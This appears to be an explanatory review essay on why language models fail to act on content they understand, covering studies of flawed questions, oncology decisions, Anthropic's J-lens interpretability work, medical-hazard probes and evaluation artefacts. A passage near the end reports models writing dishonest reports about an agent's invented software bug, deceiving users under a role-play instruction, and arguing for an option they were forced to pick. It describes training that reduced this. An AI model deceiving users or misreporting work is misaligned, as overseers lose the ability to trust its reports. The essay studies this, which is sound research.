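Sometimes the right action is to object to a question rather than answer it. For *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 science questions flawed by contradictions, missing information or false premises. They tested four older, non-reasoning models on 1,000 questions that two annotators had both judged unanswerable. Each model received every question with three different prompts. The first asked for an answer. The second also told the model to say so if a problem with the question prevented a valid answer. The third asked whether the question had such a problem.

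| Model | Simple request | Request with hint | Asked about problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The percentages are the shares of questions where the model recognised the flaw. They give a range for the conditional failure rate, not an exact figure. Qwen2.5 failed to object to between 89% and 94% of the questions in which it found a problem when asked, and GPT-4 failed to object to between 60% and 74%.

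The last column may overstate what the models knew. Every test question was faulty, so a model that always claimed to find a problem would score 100%. Ejaz and colleagues found that models asked to judge definitions often rejected correct ones, and the same tendency could raise the scores here. Testing the models on an equal number of sound questions would show by how much. A model can also reject a question for a partly wrong reason. One question says that several decks of cards contain 543 clubs in total and that Jake holds 561 of them. GPT-4 correctly noted that Jake has more clubs than exist, but added that a standard deck has only 13, which isn't a contradiction when there are several decks. Given the simple request, it calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93.

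The hint separates some of the explanations. It includes a reminder that a question may be faulty and makes clear that the user would accept an objection, so it should help whether the model wasn't checking for flaws or tended not to refuse. Every model scored higher with the hint, and Qwen2.5's score almost quadrupled. But even with the hint, Qwen2.5 missed most of the flaws it reported when asked directly. The direct question may have made it check more carefully, or only made it more likely to say yes.

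Ahn and colleagues examined 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 identified a problem with a question when asked, but otherwise answered the question normally. In about 35%, it went straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered a part of the question that made sense, and in about 12% it gave a helpful-looking reply instead of objecting. One question in the second group wrongly equates quenching with tempering, two ways of treating metal, and then asks about enthalpy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the error. Many users would want both the explanation and the correction, so GPT-4 failed more by omitting the correction than by answering.

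According to Ahn and colleagues, the models fail because they start answering before deciding whether to answer. They therefore trained Qwen2.5 to begin each response with a marker showing whether it would diagnose the question or answer it. The training examples came from the model's own responses to the simple request and to the direct question. Qwen2.5's score with the simple request rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, while its accuracy on difficult science questions hardly changed. Since no stronger model supplied the examples, the original model must already have been able to produce much of what it needed to improve.

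This kind of training can also make a model flag sound questions as faulty. In a version trained on GPT-4's responses instead, the model chose the diagnosis marker for 54% of the faulty questions, but also for 20% of the difficult science questions and 32% of a set of questions about causes. It usually still answered these sound questions normally. The marker didn't determine the response to faulty questions either, since about a quarter of all responses to them diagnosed a problem after the marker for answering.

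### Naming the right treatment but not choosing it

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. All but one of the models were released between December 2025 and April 2026. Most of the decisions came from clinical guidelines, and the rest came from published case reports. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final decision did not earn full marks. Zhang and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-action gap.

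These percentages are shares of all items, including those where the model never mentioned the right step, so they are lower than the conditional failure rate, which counts only items where the model did mention it. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the largest gap, 9.1%, and answered 31.8% of the guideline items correctly. If its reasoning named the right step whenever it answered correctly, and if its gap was the same on guideline items as overall, its conditional failure rate would be about 22%. The same calculation gives about 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the smallest gap, 3.1%. By this estimate, the two models are closer than their gaps suggest, because Gemini also gave far fewer correct answers.

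Zhang and colleagues describe these cases as failures of decision, not knowledge, but their scorer detects only whether the reasoning mentioned the right step. In one typical pattern, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the correct one among them and then asked for more information. In another, the model identified the test result that should have determined the treatment but presented several treatments side by side. In both patterns, the model may not have known which treatment to give. Two cancer specialists agreed with 93% of the scorer's verdicts in a sample, but they were checking whether it had marked the decisions correctly, not whether the model favoured the step it had mentioned.

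The step came up in the model's written reasoning, so the explanation can't be that the model never thought of it. Either it couldn't choose among the options or it was too cautious to commit to one. Asking the model which option it favours, then comparing its answer with its final decision, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Pushing models to be more decisive could do harm, because on about 84% of the guideline items the right course was to ask for more information before acting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the two models that committed to a step most often, acted too early or without the necessary information on about 21% of these items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Gemini's small knowledge-to-action gap therefore came partly from committing more often, frequently to the wrong step.

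## What happens inside a model when content is understood but not used?

In the cancer-care study, a correct treatment could appear in a model's reasoning but not in its decision. But a model's activations can contain content that never appears in its written reasoning. To find out what happens to that content, researchers have to read the activations and change them.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, did this with several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They argue that the models can report and reason with a small set of their representations, and that a much larger amount of their processing doesn't depend on this set. They compare the set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain uses to make information available to many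 processes at once. The comparison is about access in roughly Block's sense, and the researchers take no position on whether models experience anything.

If they are right, a model could pass some comprehension tests even if it lacks the representations it would need to use the same content in a new task.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns the activations at any layer and word position into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write, next or later on. Researchers using it don't have to choose in advance one piece of information to look for, as they do with a probe.

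To build the lens, Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to the activations at one layer affect the activations at the last layer, from which the model predicts the next word. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian. The effects vary with the text. Activations that represent France might make "Paris" more likely in a text about capitals and "wine" more likely in a text about exports. The researchers wanted the general tendency, so they averaged the tables over 1,000 samples of text:

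J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activations at layer ℓ and word position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activations at the same position or a later one. To read a set of activations h_ℓ, the researchers calculate:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying by J_ℓ converts the activations into their average effect on the last layer, and norm rescales the result. The model's own table, W_U, gives each word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

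The method also gives each word its own direction, meaning a pattern of activations that tends to make the model write that word. The J-space consists of all the activations that a few of these directions can produce together:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

Each v is the direction for one word, and each a is a weight of zero or more. The researchers usually set k to 25 or less, because only about that many directions were noticeably active at once. This description only partly fits real activations. At one point in a text, they might contain four units of "Spanish", two units of "language" and a large remainder that no short list of words can describe. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

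The lists of words make little sense in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and in the last few layers they mostly show the word the model is about to write. The experiments therefore concentrate on the layers in between.

### Replacing one concept with another

A word on the list is decodable, but it could still be inert. To check, the researchers swap two words' directions and see whether the model's answer changes. If V contains the directions for the two words, the steps are:

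c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Multiplying the activations h by the matrix V⁺ gives the amount of each direction they contain, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the activations contain five units of "Spanish" and one of "French", they contain one unit of "Spanish" and five of "French" after the swap. Any part of the activations that isn't a combination of the two directions stays the same.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, and the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

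This shows that the J-space can affect reasoning, but other parts of the activations might affect it just as much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part made up only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, or only 6% when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space at later layers. Most of the representation of "spider" therefore seems to contribute little to this kind of reasoning, even though a probe could find it.

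### A passage in Spanish

In the experiment most relevant to the gap between understanding content and using it, Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage of Spanish prose that never names its language. The model then had to do various tasks that depend on the language, with and without "Spanish" swapped for "French".

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
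| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

The researchers repeated this with eight passages. The model's answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap almost every time, but the swap largely didn't affect how the model continued the passage or whether it detected the inserted sentence. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens list about equally often in all the tasks. So when the model continued the passage, its representation of the language was decodable but inert, like many of the hidden maps that Lepori and colleagues studied.

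"What language is this?" is a comprehension question, and the other tasks use the same content. After the swap, the model answered the comprehension question wrongly but still wrote Spanish, so a model can fail to report something that it uses well. The answer to the question about an author, however, changed along with the answer to the comprehension question. Both answers apparently depend on the same representation, which is a reason to trust comprehension questions that make a model name the content itself.

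The contrast may be partly due to where the researchers made the swap. They changed the activations at the words of the question, but the model could still use the passage. It may need only the Spanish words to continue the passage in Spanish, whereas it has to identify the language before it can name an author. That would still support the idea that the two tasks work differently, but it would be less surprising that the model kept writing fluent Spanish. Eight passages are also too few to estimate how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

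### Counting characters without naming the number

In the Spanish experiment, the relevant word was on the J-lens list whether or not the model needed it. A second experiment used information that normally stays off the list. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters each line contains to break the next one at the right point.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages of this kind and three tasks: continue the text, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. When continuing one passage, the model broke the line at about the right place, although no numbers appeared on the J-lens list. When asked for the count, it answered "46", and numbers appeared on the list at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at more than 20 positions.

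The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The stated count changed to "65" and its first letter to "S", but the line break stayed where it was. Across the eleven passages, the stated count and first letter reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not.

The unchanged line break is less informative than it looks, because swapping the amounts of "forty-six" and "sixty-six" in the activations changes almost nothing if both amounts are close to zero. More importantly, the model could break lines correctly without the count on the list, and the count appeared there when the task required it.

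The same thing happened with grammar. The model read a passage after one of two requests. When asked to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear on the list. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, it answered correctly, and "adjective" or a related word appeared on the list at three positions in the passage.

A comprehension question may therefore bring content into the J-space as well as test whether it is available. If so, "When is the bridge closed?" could make a model represent the closure in a form that it can reason with, while a request to plan a delivery round might not. The model would then plan the round badly despite answering the question correctly, even though it hadn't lost the information in between. This would resemble Stich's suggestion that asking people about enlarged pupils could lead them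 to form a new belief. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test a case like the delivery round, and they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

The J-space also has limited room. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were on the J-lens lists at any point, and earlier words soon disappeared. The model can still look back at them, but a rule from several pages earlier may not return to the J-space unless something in the current task prompts it. The rule may also have to compete with other work. When the model had to think about a concept and solve a sum silently while copying a sentence, the answer to the sum appeared in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was its only extra task.

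### How widely can a model use one representation?

If the J-space works like a workspace, a single concept in it should be available for many purposes. To test this, the researchers wrote 16 sentence templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", with four each for countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four words, so each template allowed 12 swaps of one word for another, for a total of 192 trials. A trial succeeded if the model's most likely answer became the correct one for the new word.

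Only 76 swaps (40%) succeeded. When the researchers removed twice as much of the old concept and added twice as much of the new one, 101 (53%) succeeded. A success at double strength is weaker evidence about normal processing, because the model might never produce such activations by itself.

The results varied greatly by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The other 34 successes came from 96 month and animal swaps, and months did better than animals. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the finding with an example of replacing France with China, which changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Countries were the most successful category, so this example makes the overall results look better than they were.

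Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. With small numbers, for example, the model may calculate outside the J-space. It may also represent them in the J-space in a form that doesn't match the directions for single number words, in which case the lens would be the cause of the failure. The 60% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model is unable to use a concept flexibly. In these trials, the model knew the original facts, and only the researchers' substitution failed.

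### Removing the most active part of the J-space

The swaps changed one concept at a time. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues ablated (removed) the ten most active J-space directions at every word position across a range of layers, widening the range for heavier ablation. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation would interfere with its silent reasoning and not simply stop it from writing the answer.

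The model was then tested on fourteen tasks. On five, its scores stayed close to normal even under heavy ablation. On seven, they fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with no ablation.

| Little affected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| Extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD) | Summarising a text |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | Questions needing two steps of reasoning |
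| Classifying sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Finding the odd one out | Translating |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks were the same set of mathematical word problems, with and without written reasoning.

The model could still pass SQuAD, a comprehension test, without the most active part of its J-space. But heavy ablation of the J-space reduced its accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. This is good evidence that some comprehension tests don't require the machinery a model needs to use what it has read more flexibly.

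But summarising is also a comprehension task, which teachers use to check whether pupils have understood a text, and ablation removed much of the model's ability to do it. On tests of knowledge, the ablated model did as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions but much worse on trivia questions without options. The trivia result fits poorly with the researchers' description of one-step factual recall as a task that doesn't require the J-space.

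The form of the answer may matter more than whether a task tests comprehension or use. In all five tasks where performance held up, the model could choose from a few possible answers or copy words from the prompt. In most of the tasks where performance got worse, it had to produce something the prompt did not contain. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can use a text should therefore be more cautious about a high score for extraction than for summarising.

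Some of this pattern could come from the ablation itself. A summary or sonnet gives the model many chances to go wrong, and one bad word can affect those that follow. The ablation also spares the likely next words, which protects a short answer better than a long one, because the words a model plans to use later in a sentence are not spared. Neither explanation fits the two-step questions, where performance fell sharply even though the answers are short.

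### How written reasoning protects arithmetic

On the math word problems, ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think this is because the model can write down intermediate results instead of holding them in the J-space.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, so it had to hold the intermediate results internally. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens lists about 71% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 at about 79% and 49 only near the end. Changing the activations for one of these numbers altered the answer mainly when the change was made at the layers where that number had appeared.

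A model without written reasoning therefore has to complete all three steps before it runs out of layers, and each step needs the previous result to still be available. If the ablation removes "21", the model has nothing to double. When the model writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can read 21 from the text and start the next step from the first layer.

This would also help to explain why reasoning models did better at combining two facts. But the model must still work out which fact to write down. If nothing in a delivery request leads it to write about the bridge, being able to reason in writing won't help it account for the closure in its plan.

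### Is an ablated model a good guide to a normal one?

The ablated model passes SQuAD but fails at two-step reasoning after researchers disabled its J-space. This doesn't show that a normal Sonnet 4.5 understands content it can't use, because the normal model has its J-space both when it answers SQuAD questions and when it moves on to another task. The normal model's SQuAD score is not evidence that its J-space is working or that anything is missing.

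We also can't infer that the normal model answers SQuAD questions without the J-space. The experiment shows that the J-space isn't necessary for a good score, but the normal model might usually use both the J-space and other processing, even if it can answer with only one of them. To explain a comprehension-use gap in a normal model, researchers would need to compare its successes and failures on the same use task and find that the relevant content was in the J-space less often when it failed.

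A smaller experiment comes closer to producing a gap between understanding and use. The model read a description that implied a country without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers used 63 descriptions for which the model could normally do both tasks reliably.

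Removing the direction for "France" at the earlier J-space layers did not stop the model from naming France when asked which country the sentence described. But it made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake when asked for a country the sentence did not describe, although this mistake was rare to begin with. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. The model could therefore pass the comprehension question but fail more often at a task that required it to avoid the same answer.

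This is the study's clearest case of a model that could still report content but was worse at using it, and both tasks required only a short answer. However, the researchers created this gap. The experiment also complicates the idea of a single workspace, because naming a country depended on the later layers, while avoiding it depended on both the earlier and later layers.

### When content reaches the J-space without changing the answer

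A model doesn't always act on the content in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of aims, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then made its reply begin by choosing the option it had rejected. "BUT" ranked highly on the J-lens list immediately afterwards, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose.

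The model could have objected, because it did so in other cases. When the researchers made it begin with a factual error or attribute an obviously wrong preference to someone else, it nearly always corrected itself or ended its reply. Its failure to object therefore looks more like a tendency to continue as it had begun than an inability to object. However, the word "BUT" is only a rough sign of what the model represented, and the researchers did not test whether removing it would change the reply.

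Training can also influence what the model does with principles it can state. The researchers took 10,000 partly completed tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection on relevant ethical principles, but never trained it on completing the tasks. An earlier version of the same model, given a list of principles, had written the reflections.

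The researchers then tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. More words related to ethics also appeared on the J-lens list before it answered. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 of these words, the score rose to 0.22, but removing them from the untrained model made no difference.

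This suggests that training a model to state a principle when asked can make it use the principle without being asked. The evidence was weaker in a second test, where a role-play instruction told the model to deceive users. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing ethical words raised it only to 0.23, so nearly half of the improvement remained. Another language model graded both tests. It is also unclear whether the same method would work for facts such as a bridge closure.

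### How far to trust the lens

The J-lens finds directions by their effect on what a model writes, so it is unsurprising that changing those directions changes the model's reports. The two-step questions provide more important evidence, because replacing an unspoken "spider" changed the number of legs the model gave in its answer.

The lens can also miss concepts that don't correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail", for example, appears only as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues developed another version that handles longer words, but it has its own problems. Content that seems to lie outside the J-space may therefore be inside it, in a part the lens can't read. Even when the right words are on the list, the lens doesn't show how they relate. "Bridge", "lorry" and "closed" could all appear without showing which vehicles the closure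 affects.

The theory also can't yet predict which tasks need the J-space. The researchers describe tasks that don't need it as automatic, and suggest that "automatic" could even be defined that way for language models. Under that definition, calling extraction automatic would only restate that it doesn't need the J-space, and couldn't explain why it survived. The researchers acknowledge that for many practical tasks they can't tell in advance whether the J-space is needed, so an evaluator can't determine this just by looking at a new comprehension test.

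Most of the main experiments used Sonnet 4.5, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment on the work, and released code and a demonstration for models that anyone can examine. Repeating the Spanish and ablation experiments on those models would show whether the pattern is specific to Claude.

### A probe for medical hazards

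Researchers can also look for unused content by comparing what a probe can find in a model with what the model writes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, using 400 short medical cases. Of these, 144 involved a hazard that called for action, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs.

A probe trained on the model's activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. In its written responses, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and report a gap of 53 percentage points "between what the model knows and what it does".

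The two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores. The 45.1% also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. Suppose two hazardous cases score 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. The order is perfect, so the AUROC is 100%, but a system that raises the alarm only above 0.35 will detect half the hazards.

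The figures can be put on the same scale by calculating an AUROC for Qwen's answers. For a system that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it detects and the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. Qwen detected 45.1% of the hazards and correctly passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases (84.4%), so its AUROC is (45.1 + 84.4) ÷ 2, or about 65%. This leaves a gap of about 33 points instead of 53.

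Even this may be too large, because a program decided whether the model had detected a hazard by looking for fixed keywords in its responses. The program could miss advice that was worded differently, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a refined version of the program, the share of hazards counted as detected rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

The probe's score may also overstate what the activations contain about hazards. A physician wrote half the cases, and 66% of those were hazardous. The other half came from real patient messages, and only 6% of those were. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the style of the text. If it learned only which set each case came from, it would correctly classify 132 of the 144 hazards and 188 of the 256 harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did considerably better, so it probably learned something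 about hazards as well. Scoring it separately on each set would show how much.

Unlike the model, the probe also learned from cases that physicians had labelled, so it could have learned to combine pieces of information that the model never combines. Its success therefore can't establish that the model had recognised the hazard, as Belinkov's work on probes makes clear.

### Trying to make the model use the information

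Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's activations. Their most successful method took the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards, then added it to the activations while the model was responding. At normal strength, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 5 that it had previously detected. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 and made the model miss 4 that it had previously detected.

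The researchers tested the method on the same cases they used to calculate the difference, so it might do worse on new ones. They also ran out of computing time before comparing the strongest version with an equally strong change in a random direction. At half that strength, the random change did more harm than good, which suggests that the chosen direction contained something useful.

A second method strengthened 20 activation features associated with hazards, but none of the model's verdicts changed. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. The features may also have merely accompanied hazards in these cases, without ever influencing the model's advice. If changing a representation doesn't correct an error, that doesn't prove the model can't use the information, because the researchers may have changed the wrong part.

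They also used an older, simpler method related to the J-lens to check whether words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" became likely at any layer. These words ranked low even for hazards the model went on to detect, so their low ranking can't explain why it missed the others. The J-lens might give a clearer answer because it can read earlier layers than the older method can. If it showed hazard-related words for the detected hazards but not for the missed ones, that would suggest that the missed information never reached a form the model could reason with.

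A simpler step would be to ask the model directly whether each case contains a hazard. An evaluator could then count the cases where it answered yes but still gave routine advice. A probe and the original advice alone don't show how often the model recognizes a hazard but fails to act on it.

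## When do the tests themselves produce the gap?

Putting the medical probe and the model's answers on the same scale reduced the reported gap from 53 percentage points to about 33, although the model had not changed. Other gaps may also be overstated, because a use task usually requires more of a model than a comprehension question does, and evaluators make mistakes in marking both.

### Competence and performance

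Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make this distinction before they conclude from a machine's failure that it lacks an ability.

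Babies drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists avoided this problem by showing babies one object resting on a surface and another floating in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating one, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle like this can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar.

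Firestone's machine examples are mostly image classifiers. Some label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. Another failure is harder to attribute to the test. People needed six examples to solve a puzzle about whether two shapes were the same, while the best classifier was not significantly better than chance after a million.

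In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. A competent model can still fail a test because the test also demands something unrelated to that competence, because the model can't do enough computation before it must answer, or because another process inside the model interferes.

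Irrelevant demands are the most familiar of these obstacles. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) mentions models' difficulty counting the r's in "strawberry", which normally arises because they receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't answer in the format a test requires may still give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be uneven. In one study, people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

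Researchers sometimes disagree about which of a test's demands are irrelevant. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles (ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?) when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. An evaluator who sets a delivery round must likewise decide whether arithmetic with times and distances is part of using the closure rule. It is best to decide this before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any failure can be excused.

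*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) raises a more basic objection. People struggle with deeply nested sentences because their working memory is limited, but according to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle them. Even if that is true of nested sentences, a model that fails a maths problem can sometimes solve it when allowed a longer chain of thought.

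### Why small models suffer more

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, directly measured the effect of irrelevant demands. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained only to continue text. They gave each model the same problems in two forms, one more demanding than the other.

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
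|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and intuitive answers |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

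For the tasks with right and wrong answers, they calculated a demand gap from the model's accuracy p in each form:

demand gap = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) in the less demanding form − ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) in the more demanding form

For word prediction, they used the difference in the logarithm of the word's probability.

Models generally did better in the less demanding form, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The effect of size was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for resisting intuitive answers. In the Pythia family, though, the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in training, on digit patterns and word prediction. On both tasks, it showed the ability earlier in the less demanding form.

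They suggest that larger models are better at interpreting a question or remembering a result while reading further text. For the digit patterns, guessing could also explain the trend. Suppose a model can work out 20% of the answers and otherwise picks at random from four options. It will score 20% when it writes its answers and 40% when it chooses, a demand gap of 0.98. A model that can work out 80% will score 80% and 85%, a gap of 0.35. The gap shrinks even though neither model has trouble with the format. Guessing can't explain the grammar result in this way, because both forms of that test offer two sentences. Nor can it explain the word prediction result, because that test has no list of options.

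The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these gaps don't apply to current models. But many evaluators also pair a multiple-choice comprehension question with a use task that requires a written plan. If weak models fail the use task because of the plan's format, the gap between comprehension and use will shrink in stronger models even if they are no better at using what they read. However, choosing an answer isn't always easier than writing one, especially when some of the wrong options are designed to be hard to rule out, as in *The Generative AI Paradox*.

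The use task may also be harder than the comprehension test. Planning a round with twelve stops is harder than finding a closing time, and an evaluator can measure this difficulty by stating the closure in the request, much as Lepori and colleagues described the hidden grid outright. Irrelevant material can lower people's accuracy too. The 14 participants whom Emura and Sugawara analysed answered 95% of questions about plausible sentences correctly, but 88% when the sentences also contained sums they could ignore.

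### Doing the wrong task

A model can also fail because it has misunderstood what to do. In the n-back task, a standard test of working memory, participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter n places earlier. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse at 2-back and 3-back than at 1-back, and concluded that it had a memory limit of about three items, similar to people's.

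In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) repeated the test with eight models. Besides saying whether the letters matched, the models had to name the earlier letter, which showed which letter they were using. Each trial began with a full demonstration, followed by 24 new letters. The table shows how often the models named the right letter.

| Models | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
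|---|---|---|---|
| Four weakest models | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Gemma 2 27B and GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51–57% | 36–43% |
| Qwen 2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 81–99% | 84–93% |

When instructed to name the letter two places back, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, almost always named the letter one place back. A person who followed the wrong rule this consistently would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. In a separate practice session with corrections, the model never gave two correct answers in a row in ten attempts.

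Gemma 2 27B usually started with the right rule but drifted towards 1-back by about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back errors into its earlier answers, it became more likely to keep making them. Its low average therefore came partly from copying its own mistakes.

Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter 57% of the time at 10-back, or 72% after seeing examples of all the easier versions. Without those examples, its match-or-no-match answers at 10-back were 72% correct. That score isn't directly comparable with the 57%, because only 8 of the 24 letters were matches, so always answering "different" would score 67%.

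Hu and Lewis also had models recite all the recent letters before answering, and even the weak models improved greatly. The improvement doesn't show whether they had misunderstood the rule or forgotten the letters, because reciting helps with both. The original errors also don't rule out a comprehension-use gap. Qwen might have understood the 2-back instructions but failed to use them, which an evaluator can check by adding a question that asks the model to explain them.

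### Guessing and misgrading

Even if both tasks are clear and fair, lucky guesses can create a gap. Suppose a model understands 80% of the items on a comprehension test and guesses among four options on the rest. It will guess a quarter of the remaining 20% correctly, so it passes 85%. If it succeeds at the use task on every item it understands and fails on all the others, it will fail on the 5% it passed by luck. It therefore fails the use task on 5.9% of the items it passed (0.05 ÷ 0.85), even though it used everything it understood.

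Now suppose the grader also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct uses. This adds 5% of 80%, or 4% of all items, and raises the rate to 0.09 ÷ 0.85 = 10.6%. In general:

false rate = ((1 − K)G + KM) ÷ (K + (1 − K)G)

K is the share of items the model comprehends, G is its chance of guessing correctly, and M is the share of correct uses that the grader rejects.

| Share comprehended | Answer options | False rate, perfect grading | False rate, 5% of correct uses rejected |
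|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 2 | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| 40% | 4 | 27.3% | 30.9% |

Guessing matters most for weak models and grading errors for strong ones. The same calculation can estimate how often a model fails to use what it understood from the observed failure rate. With 80% comprehension, four options and 5% misgrading, an observed failure rate of 20% would mean that the model failed to use about 10.5% of what it understood. Lucky guesses on the use task instead hide failures, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled their error rate for yes-or-no questions.

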